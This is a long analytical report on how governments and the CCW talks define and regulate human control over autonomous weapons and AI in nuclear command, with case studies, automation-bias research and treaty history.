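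Congress could turn the phrase into law without making it clearer. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would involve. Separate bill text from Senator Coons's office (2026) sets requirements that are easier to test. Operators would have to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways, and the Pentagon would have to assign each system a required level of human judgment.

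Pentagon AI projects don't consistently follow the department's existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials working on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

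### "Human responsibility"

The weakest expression is "human responsibility", which concerns who answers for an attack afterwards. CCW members agreed in 2019 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because machines can't be accountable. The Senate committee's bill uses a similar phrase, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, as summarised by the Department of Defense, also requires appropriate care from anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon.

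A rule that only requires a human to be responsible permits any degree of autonomy. A commander could release an autonomous weapon over a city for a month and accept the blame for whatever it did. The rule is still useful because a commander who expects to face a court has a reason to be careful. However, it works badly if the commander couldn't reasonably have foreseen the error, because criminal law usually requires intent or at least recklessness.

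### Five components that someone could test

None of these phrases gives an engineer or an inspector much to measure. It helps to break control into five components, each of which is a matter of degree:

1. Knowledge of the target and setting: what the person knows about what the weapon will hit and which civilians are nearby, and whether any of it comes from a source other than the machine.
2. Limits on area and duration: how far the weapon can travel and how long it can go on attacking before it shuts down or needs fresh orders.
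3. Time to judge: how many seconds or minutes a person has for each decision, given the number of decisions that arrive together.
4. Power to abort: whether a person can stop the attack, how quickly, and what the weapon does if it loses contact.
5. A named responsible person: who authorised this use, and whether a record shows what that person knew at the time.

The components of human control can partly substitute for one another. A weapon that nobody can recall may be acceptable if it searches one square kilometre of empty sea for two minutes, but not if it searches a town for six hours. A definition that requires the same human action every time, such as a button press, doesn't account for this, while one that leaves everything to context sets no requirement that a government could fail to meet.

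### Four weapons that strain the definitions

A naval mine is the oldest of the difficult cases. Some mines explode on contact, and others react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure. The crew that lays a mine chooses its location and setting, but knows nothing about the ship that will pass and usually can't deactivate the mine afterward. The mine meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon even though it uses no AI. States addressed this lack of control in the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines, which limits how long mines stay dangerous. Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and anchored ones must become harmless if they break loose. But a general exemption for "mines" could cover a very capable autonomous weapon, such as the American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War, which was moored, detected submarines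 by sound and released a homing torpedo at them.

The Phalanx gun, which defends many warships against missiles, can search, track and fire automatically. A missile skimming the waves may appear less than a minute before it hits, so a crew that had to approve each burst could lose the ship. But the gun has a short range and looks for fast objects closing on the ship, and sailors nearby know what is around them and can switch it off. They exercise most of their judgment beforehand, when they decide to put the gun in automatic mode. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive weapons like this from senior approval, provided that they don't select people as targets. Even so, in February 1991, during the Gulf War, an automatic Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at decoy material that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released, and several rounds struck the *Missouri*.

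A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, homes in on radar signals. An anti-radar missile does much the same, but a pilot normally fires it at a radar already known to be there, and it flies for minutes at most. The Harpy can search for hours, so its user may know only that enemy radars are probably somewhere in the area. A radar is much easier to recognise than a person, but its signal doesn't show whether the enemy has put it beside a hospital, or whether a civilian convoy has stopped next to it since launch. Human control of such a weapon therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the search area, the length of the search, and how recently anyone looked at the ground below.

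The Brookings glossary quotes a definition of an intelligent swarm as a network of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate autonomously under "some degree of mission-level human direction". Even if each drone must ask permission before attacking, a large swarm can send requests faster than its operator can assess them. If one person supervises 40 drones and each finds a possible target every four minutes, ten requests arrive each minute, which leaves six seconds for each one. Doubling the number of drones halves that time, even though the human is still formally in the loop. A rule could therefore cap the number of requests per operator, or require drones to hold fire when requests pile up.

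### Lavender and approval in seconds

The same difficulty arises with AI systems that are not weapons. In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described an AI system called Lavender, which rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army let units adopt Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred by hand and finding the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

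The Israeli military disputed the account, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the definitions in international law. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the records of individual strikes. The two accounts also differ less over what the software was than over how people used it. The same code could serve as a database if analysts checked each target carefully, or as a kill list if they rushed.

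If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would catch a mistaken identification only when the machine had selected a woman. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) asks whether an operator in this position knows what is happening on the ground and has considered the alternatives. By the officers' account, the answer is mostly no, although a person approved every strike.

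The four expressions lead to quite different conclusions about these cases. Some entries in the table are judgements, especially where the outcome depends on how an army uses the weapon.

| Case | Place in the loop | Directive 3000.09 | Brookings definition of meaningful control | Human responsibility alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Out, once laid | Not covered | Doubtful, worse the longer it lies | Permitted |
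| Ship's defensive gun | On | Permitted, no senior review | Met by a trained, alert crew | Permitted |
| Radar-hunting munition | Out | Permitted after senior review | Depends on area and duration | Permitted |
| Drone swarm | In, on or out | Depends on who selects targets | Fails if requests outpace the operator | Permitted |
| Target list approved in 20 seconds | In | Software not covered | Fails | Permitted |

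The target list gets the top score on the loop test and the ship's gun gets a lower one, even though the person using the list has almost no control and the ship's crew has a good deal.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students monitored accurate instruments in a simulated flight, some with a highly reliable automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

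A newer experiment is closer to a targeting decision. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed more than 500 people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one image again without its mark, decided which it was, and heard a robot agree or disagree at random before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Some of that deference may have been reasonable, since an unsure person might expect a robot adviser to do better than chance. But participants deferred even though the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong.

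Neither experiment tested serving soldiers, and the largest study, by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), did not either. In that study, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the system slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. Training may therefore help, but a short course could leave operators knowing just enough to rely on the system too much.

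Evidence from real operations suggests that military training can make the problem worse. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

An army could measure the bias in its staff by planting known errors among the machine's recommendations. Suppose that 10% of the machine's targets are wrong and reviewers never reject a correct one. Then 10% of approved targets are wrong if reviewers catch no errors, about 5% if they catch half, and about 1% if they catch nine in ten. An officer who catches all of 29 planted errors has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90%. The test would have to match the time pressure of real operations, because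 a reviewer who knows it is a test and has ten minutes for each target will score much better than one who has 20 seconds.

### Identical words, different degrees of autonomy

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses. Melanie Sisson of Brookings focuses on ensuring that humans make the decision to launch certain cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

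The Shenzhen understanding shows the danger. In one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone strike, while the second might cover only the opening of a war. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the commitment will work. Both presidents could field every weapon in the table and still, by their own reading, keep the commitment.

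Chinese official language is similarly open to interpretation. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). But a paper China submitted to the CCW in 2018 described lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly, with features such as no human intervention at any point in the task and no way to terminate it, so a weapon with an off switch might not count. The ambiguity may be deliberate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) finds strategic ambiguity in Chinese official, military and academic writing, and an emphasis on human control led by the Communist Party. Control of that kind could mean that the machine obeys the political leadership, not that an operator can refuse the machine's advice. American vagueness is just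 as useful to Washington, since the level of human judgment that counts as "appropriate" can shrink as weapons get faster.

Experts have worked on the problem longer than governments have. The Brookings dialogue, which Tsinghua University in Beijing co-hosts, began in 2019. Participants soon found that the lack of shared definitions limited them (Brookings, 2025), and they still publish separate American and Chinese glossaries. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) claims that the American side's terminology does not include meaningful human control. That is a fair description of Directive 3000.09, but the American experts' glossary does define the phrase, with a note that official policy overrides it.

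A shared definition would first have to say which decisions it covers, particularly whether "major" means a strike, an operation or a war. It would also have to say whether decision-support software, cyber tools and mines count, since Directive 3000.09 omits all three. Then it would need values, or at least ranges, for the five components, including how large an area, how many hours, how many seconds per decision, and what happens when the link fails. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* adds that the person must be able to understand why the system chose a target and to refuse its recommendation.

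Neither government is likely to publish exact limits, because an enemy who knew how many seconds an operator has could time an attack to overwhelm them. The two sides could more realistically start by working through the same invented cases, such as the swarm of 40 drones, and stating which they would consider under human control. Their answers would show where they disagree despite using the same phrase, without either side describing a real weapon.

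## Limits on autonomous weapons

Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would ban some of these weapons outright and permit the rest under conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, has argued for the best-known version since 2021. In September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on a much more limited version, and two months later they put off deciding whether to make it law.

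### What each tier would do

The ban would cover two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is a weapon whose effects its users can't adequately predict, such as one whose software keeps learning after launch. A commander who doesn't know roughly what a weapon will hit can't judge whether using it is lawful. The other is a weapon that attacks people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a clause covering anything "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording very close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The clause would also cover a weapon whose target profile (the pattern its sensors search for) represents a person. A munition that searches for the outline of a tank would remain lawful, even though it kills the crew.

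The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not seriously endanger them and civilians. It adds that police forces might use such weapons at home and that armed groups might acquire them. But a soldier in an empty field is a lawful target, and a state at war may not want to give up a cheap way of attacking him. States can also abandon bans of this kind when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines since late 2025, citing the danger from Russia.

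Autonomous weapons not covered by the ban would be legal, with limits on what they attack, where, for how long and under whose supervision. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. The bus is a lawful target during the trip, but may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it.

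Limits on area and duration give a weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a drone's software takes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If the drone examines 20 civilian vehicles in a short search of a small area, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2%. If it examines 2,000 over several hours, the chance is about 86%. Supervision is for the remaining cases, where someone has to notice that the situation on the ground has changed and switch the weapon off in time. Interest in these ideas extends beyond campaigners. The CCW's expert group discussed limits on targets, duration and the scope of operations in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

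### The elements of 4 September 2026

The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) had a three-year mandate to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. It met formally for 30 days in all. On the last day its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, and the group adopted its report that night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced a consensus of 128 states. In practice, consensus means that no party to the convention objected.

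After years of work on a definition of autonomous weapons, delegations were still arguing in September 2025 about whether it should include the word "lethal" (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention.

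Before the group adopted the final wording, in den Bosch explained how he read it, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. In his reading, because the definition uses the words "is capable of", a drone that can choose its own targets counts as an autonomous weapon whatever its maker designed it for. He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". A weapon appears to fall outside the definition if officers choose a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it. It falls inside if they send it to look for any tank in a district, because the machine then decides which objects to attack.

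The rest of the text shrank as the deadline approached. The chair's drafts of May and December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. His July 2026 draft omitted that restriction but still banned uses whose effects the user couldn't anticipate and limit, and still required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegations removed those provisions at the final session. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, records that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs for the sake of agreement.

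| Issue | ICRC proposal | Elements of 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban | No specific ban; people must be able to understand the anticipated effects |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No specific ban |
| Permitted targets | Military by nature only | No such limit |
| Human role | Detailed measures for control | "Control and human judgment", with some basic measures |
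| Reliability and traceability | Required | Both terms deleted |
| Legal force | Binding protocol | Undecided |

France also noted that the elements don't settle when a state must repeat its legal review of a weapon after changing it, how far a system may alter its own mission, what tests it must pass, or how accountability would work in practice. Türkiye stated for the record that the word "must" in the text only restates obligations that each state already has. The group's main achievements were the definition and general acceptance that lawful use requires control and human judgment. That phrase is broad enough to leave room for most of the disagreements over "human control" described earlier.

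### What governments want

The following week, delegations gave their views at a preparatory meeting for the November conference, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate was the most direct, saying he saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction or prohibition. He claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with the laws of war. He accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods.

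The American delegation was much more positive about the talks and praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment. It asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law to these weapons. Its statement didn't mention prohibitions or binding rules. Israel briefly stressed that the elements do not prejudge the outcome and that it was ready to continue the talks. India wanted enough time for structured deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye had already told the expert group that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

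Ukraine uses autonomous drones in its defence against Russia, so its position is a useful test of whether a state at war could accept new rules. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or would allow one. However, allowing a protocol doesn't mean accepting every clause the ICRC wants, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would severely affect Ukraine's army.

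On the other side, Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would settle none of the outstanding issues. Brazil, which had delivered a joint statement for 47 states the week before, called simply extending the talks unacceptable, and Algeria had spoken for the African parties. Ireland counted a majority of the convention's members in favour of negotiating. The supporters were fairly flexible on form. Norway wanted a binding instrument supplemented by guidelines and other practical measures, and France preferred a negotiating mandate but would accept less. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, said that a premature treaty without the states that build and use these weapons would hardly be effective.

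### China's five criteria

China's statement at the meeting was only a few sentences long. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone. That sounds closer to the treaty's supporters than to Russia, and China has backed a ban in principle since 2018. The ban would be very narrow, because of how China defines the weapon. The paper it submitted to the CCW that year gave five characteristics, and another in 2022 used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

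1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

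Real weapons can be tried against the list.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Can't be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moored contact mine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Usually | Largely | No |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | Yes, after launch | Depends on the model | No | No |
| Ship's defensive gun | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Drone that attacks after losing its link | Yes | Only after the link fails | Yes, while out of contact | No | Not as far as is known |

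None of these weapons has all five features. The contact mine, a nineteenth-century technology, comes closest and lacks only the ability to learn. The requirement that a weapon evolve would by itself exempt nearly everything in service, since an army has good reason to freeze a weapon's software after testing it. A weapon with all five features would also be close to useless, because its owner could not aim it or call it back. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so China could sign a ban in these terms without giving up any weapons.

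The scope of China's definition depends on whether a weapon must have all five features or just one. If any one feature other than lethality were enough, the test would be stricter than the ICRC's in places, and "can't be stopped" would cover many mines and some missiles. China's 2022 paper also describes the five as a list that others could add to, and it calls for regulation of the "acceptable" weapons that remain under human control. But it presents the five as characteristics of one type of weapon, which favours the narrow reading that all are required. Asking China's delegation which existing weapon it considers unacceptable would be a quick way to find out which reading it intends.

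### The review conference and the consensus rule

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed launching negotiations on a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the negotiators to finish a protocol within a year. In September 2025, 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, and more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference.

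The UN talks on autonomous weapons ran through the last night and ended early on 21 November. LB.ua, relaying The Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the proceedings and that the United States didn't support binding rules either. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, told reporters, so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to work on the instrument, which will address how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is due to recommend what legal form it should take, possibly a binding protocol.

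The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for elements. Thoni also expects the work to separate weapons that the law can prohibit from those it can regulate, so the two-tier structure remains. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. According to Anews, procedural disputes also prevented the conference from carrying out its regular formal review of the convention and its existing protocols.

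The consensus rule explains much of this. Any party can block any wording, so the text that survives is roughly what the least willing party can accept. In September this process removed the ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC says had broad support, and in November it replaced a verb.

The rule also put some pressure on the opponents. The expert group's mandate was over, and without a new decision the group would have ended. Supporters would have lost the one forum where they can talk to all the major military powers. Opponents would have risked the issue moving to a body where they have no veto, such as the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots had openly named as the alternative. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive. Both sides therefore had a reason to continue the CCW process, and the American delegation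 had itself used the word "develop" in September.

In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC describes the text as a call to negotiate an instrument. Two years earlier the committee had approved a resolution by 161 votes to 3 with 13 abstentions, but that one authorised only two days of informal consultations, according to Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The majority has hardly grown because it had little room to grow, but it is now asking for more.

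### Does existing law already do the job?

The main objection to a treaty is that existing law is enough. States widely agree that this law applies to autonomous weapons, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (the laws of war) and human rights law all cover them. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. An officer who releases a drone that he knows can't tell a bus from a tank is already breaking the law, so a treaty would add little beyond another ground for prosecution. Opponents also worry that a ban on the whole category would forbid some weapons that might cause less civilian harm than soldiers do. Russia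 makes this argument, which isn't absurd, but its delegate offered no evidence.

Advocates of specific limits argue that general legal duties don't answer the questions that autonomy raises. A commander might want to send drones to hunt military trucks on the edge of a town for six hours. The law requires feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify whether six hours is too long, or whether someone must be able to recall the drones. One army's lawyers might approve the plan and another's reject it, both in good faith. Austria warned of such a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A fixed limit would make a violation easier to recognise, since nobody would have to reconstruct what the commander thought. But a six-hour limit that makes sense beside a town would be pointless in the open ocean, so a useful rule would need different limits for different settings.

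"Existing law" also isn't the same for every state. Additional Protocol I contains the most detailed rules on indiscriminate attacks and requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have never joined it. They are still bound by customary law, which includes the basic ban on indiscriminate attacks, but states disagree about what else it requires. In September, Türkiye insisted that the elements apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

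The September talks also test the objection. The ICRC and Brazil considered the paragraph on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit to be a restatement of existing law. If they were right, keeping it would have added no new duties. Some delegations may have removed it for respectable reasons, for instance because "anticipate" arguably goes further than the older treaty wording, or because they didn't want to endorse a protocol they haven't joined. Either way, they did not think it merely repeated their existing duties. They can't easily argue that the law is already clear while treating a written statement of it as a significant concession.

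States have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. General law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether blinding lasers did, and the protocol settled the question. The United States, Russia and China all joined it. Blinding lasers were much easier to give up than autonomous drones would be, since no army depended on them.

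### What a rule would change in practice

Armies are moving towards that kind of dependence. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Congress must still approve the command, which has a target date of 1 October 2027 (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*). Until then, Project Agincourt will bring operators together with entrepreneurs and move money and decisions closer to front-line units (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*).

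Much of what the command would handle lies outside any proposed limit. The Navy's MQ-25 is an uncrewed tanker aircraft, and the military's uncrewed boats in the Middle East do surveillance. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but human pilots steer most of those drones, and no version of the two-tier approach would affect a drone that a person flies into its target. Guns that defend ships against missiles would also be allowed, because a missile is military by nature and the crew can switch the gun off.

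The effect on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that the Air Force and Navy are developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, would depend on their software. If a person has to approve every target, the limits would change little. If the drone can also choose targets itself, in den Bosch's definition makes it an autonomous weapon even if nobody plans to use that mode. Its developers would have to build in limits on area, time and target type from the start. Radar-hunting munitions would stay legal if they had the same limits and a shorter search than their fuel allows.

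The biggest change would be for drones that lose contact with their operators. Jamming is the main reason armies want autonomy at the front, since a drone that can finish an attack alone is still useful when the enemy cuts its radio link. The ICRC's version would make the reported Ukrainian attack of this kind illegal, because those ten drones were searching for soldiers. The September elements probably wouldn't make it illegal. Türkiye, at least, reads them as permitting autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised beforehand. A rule could instead require these drones to turn back or crash when the link fails, but an army that obeyed it would lose the attack, to the advantage of the enemy that jammed the link. States at war therefore have a strong reason to insist that their enemies accept the same rule, and to ask how anyone would check compliance.

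Existing law already forbids attacking civilians, but to convict someone over the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a prosecutor would have to show that the person meant to attack civilians or was reckless. If a treaty required every autonomous weapon in a populated area to have a working means of recall, investigators who found no antenna in the wreck would have good evidence of a breach before they knew who launched the weapon or why.

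The expert group won't recommend a legal form until 2028. If Congress keeps to Hegseth's schedule, the new command will be operating by then, and the services will have begun training career specialists in autonomous warfare.

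## AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons

The proposed limits on autonomous weapons apply to machines that attack, so they would not cover the software that warns a president of incoming missiles. An error in that software could do far more harm than a drone striking the wrong target. Governments readily disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, so the disagreement is about the earlier steps of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where AI could shape what a leader believes before giving any order.

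### From sensor to missile

The American system is the best documented, and every nuclear-armed state needs similar steps. A missile fired from Russian soil reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast may take 10 to 15. A president who wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them has to decide within that time. Once the military has checked the warning, the president may have only a few minutes left to decide.

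The first step is to detect a missile launch. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile several minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. AI could help to distinguish a faint or unusual launch from sunlight, fires and other clutter. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, compared the public discussion in the three largest nuclear powers, and Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces the comparison. American sources emphasise the need for better integrated warning and attack assessment, Chinese sources call for better strategic early warning, and Russian sources describe a use for AI in detecting threats quickly and predicting damage. The comparison is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show what any of the three countries has installed.

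An AI system used to detect missile attacks could miss a real one or report one that isn't happening. Nobody has sensor records of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the system on test launches, space launches and simulations. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a system could do well in simulated scenarios and still struggle in actual operations. An adversary who tampered with the training data could also make the system ignore particular threats, and operators might not notice until a crisis.

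In the next step, assessment, officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado decide how confident they are that the warning is real. The United States seeks confirmation from both satellites and radars, because few faults would cause a false warning in both. AI could merge the data into one picture and estimate where the warheads will land. In 2021 experiments on other kinds of warning, NORAD used machine learning to spot changes in satellite images and other data. Its commander at the time, General Glen VanHerck, said this could reveal an adversary's preparations days in advance. Merging data is risky because a single confidence score may hide a disagreement that the officers need to know about, such as satellites showing missiles when the radars don't.

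If the warning seems real, the president joins an emergency conference call, hears from military commanders and chooses among prepared options. Software could draft those options, estimate casualties or predict how the enemy would respond. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. His command was developing AI tools to support its leaders. Some Russian sources in Saltini's comparison say AI already supports everyday decisions and is useful for planning retaliation. The risk is that the advice will be wrong or biased towards force, and too convincing. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a person's, which would worsen the automation bias that already affects people who work with reliable machines.

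In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. No government has admitted to giving this decision to a machine. The Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, probably came closest. By most accounts, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. Perimeter doesn't need AI, and a crew appears to make the final choice, although outsiders can't confirm this. The wording of North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces is more alarming. The law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command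 system, but doesn't make clear whether a machine would launch it or officers would follow standing orders.

Finally, the order has to reach the weapons. The president proves his identity with a code, and a Pentagon command centre sends a short encrypted message. Launch crews check it against codes they already hold, and no one can launch a missile alone. Land-based missiles can leave within minutes, and nobody can recall them. AI could reroute messages around damaged links or spot intruders on the network. It could also let a forged order through, or mistake a real order for an attack and block it. Blocking real orders is dangerous too, because a leader who doubts that orders will get through later has a reason to send them early.

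The weapon itself may also have some autonomy. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo built to carry a nuclear warhead, would have to travel thousands of kilometres largely by itself. A rule on NC3 would not necessarily cover that autonomy.

### The Petrov alarm and the arithmetic of warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more and rated the alarm highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he had doubts about the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

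Petrov later said he was only about half sure the alarm was false. Historians also doubt that his report alone could have started a war, because his superiors had other information and would have judged for themselves. Still, all his reasons for doubting the alarm came from outside the computer that raised it, so an officer who knew only the computer's confidence rating would have had no grounds to overrule it.

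Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any given hour is one in a million, and the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet hours. In a billion hours there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would catch 990 of them. It would also raise about a million false alarms. Only about 990 of every 1,001,000 alarms, or roughly 0.1%, would therefore be real. The officers on duty would see nearly nine false alarms a year.

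These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what would make an alarm more believable.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The system detects every attack | 0.1% |
| False alarms fall to one in a million quiet hours | 50% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to one in 1,000 per hour | 50% |
| An equally good, fully independent sensor agrees | 50% |
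| Another sensor agrees, but shares one in ten of the same false alarms | 1% |

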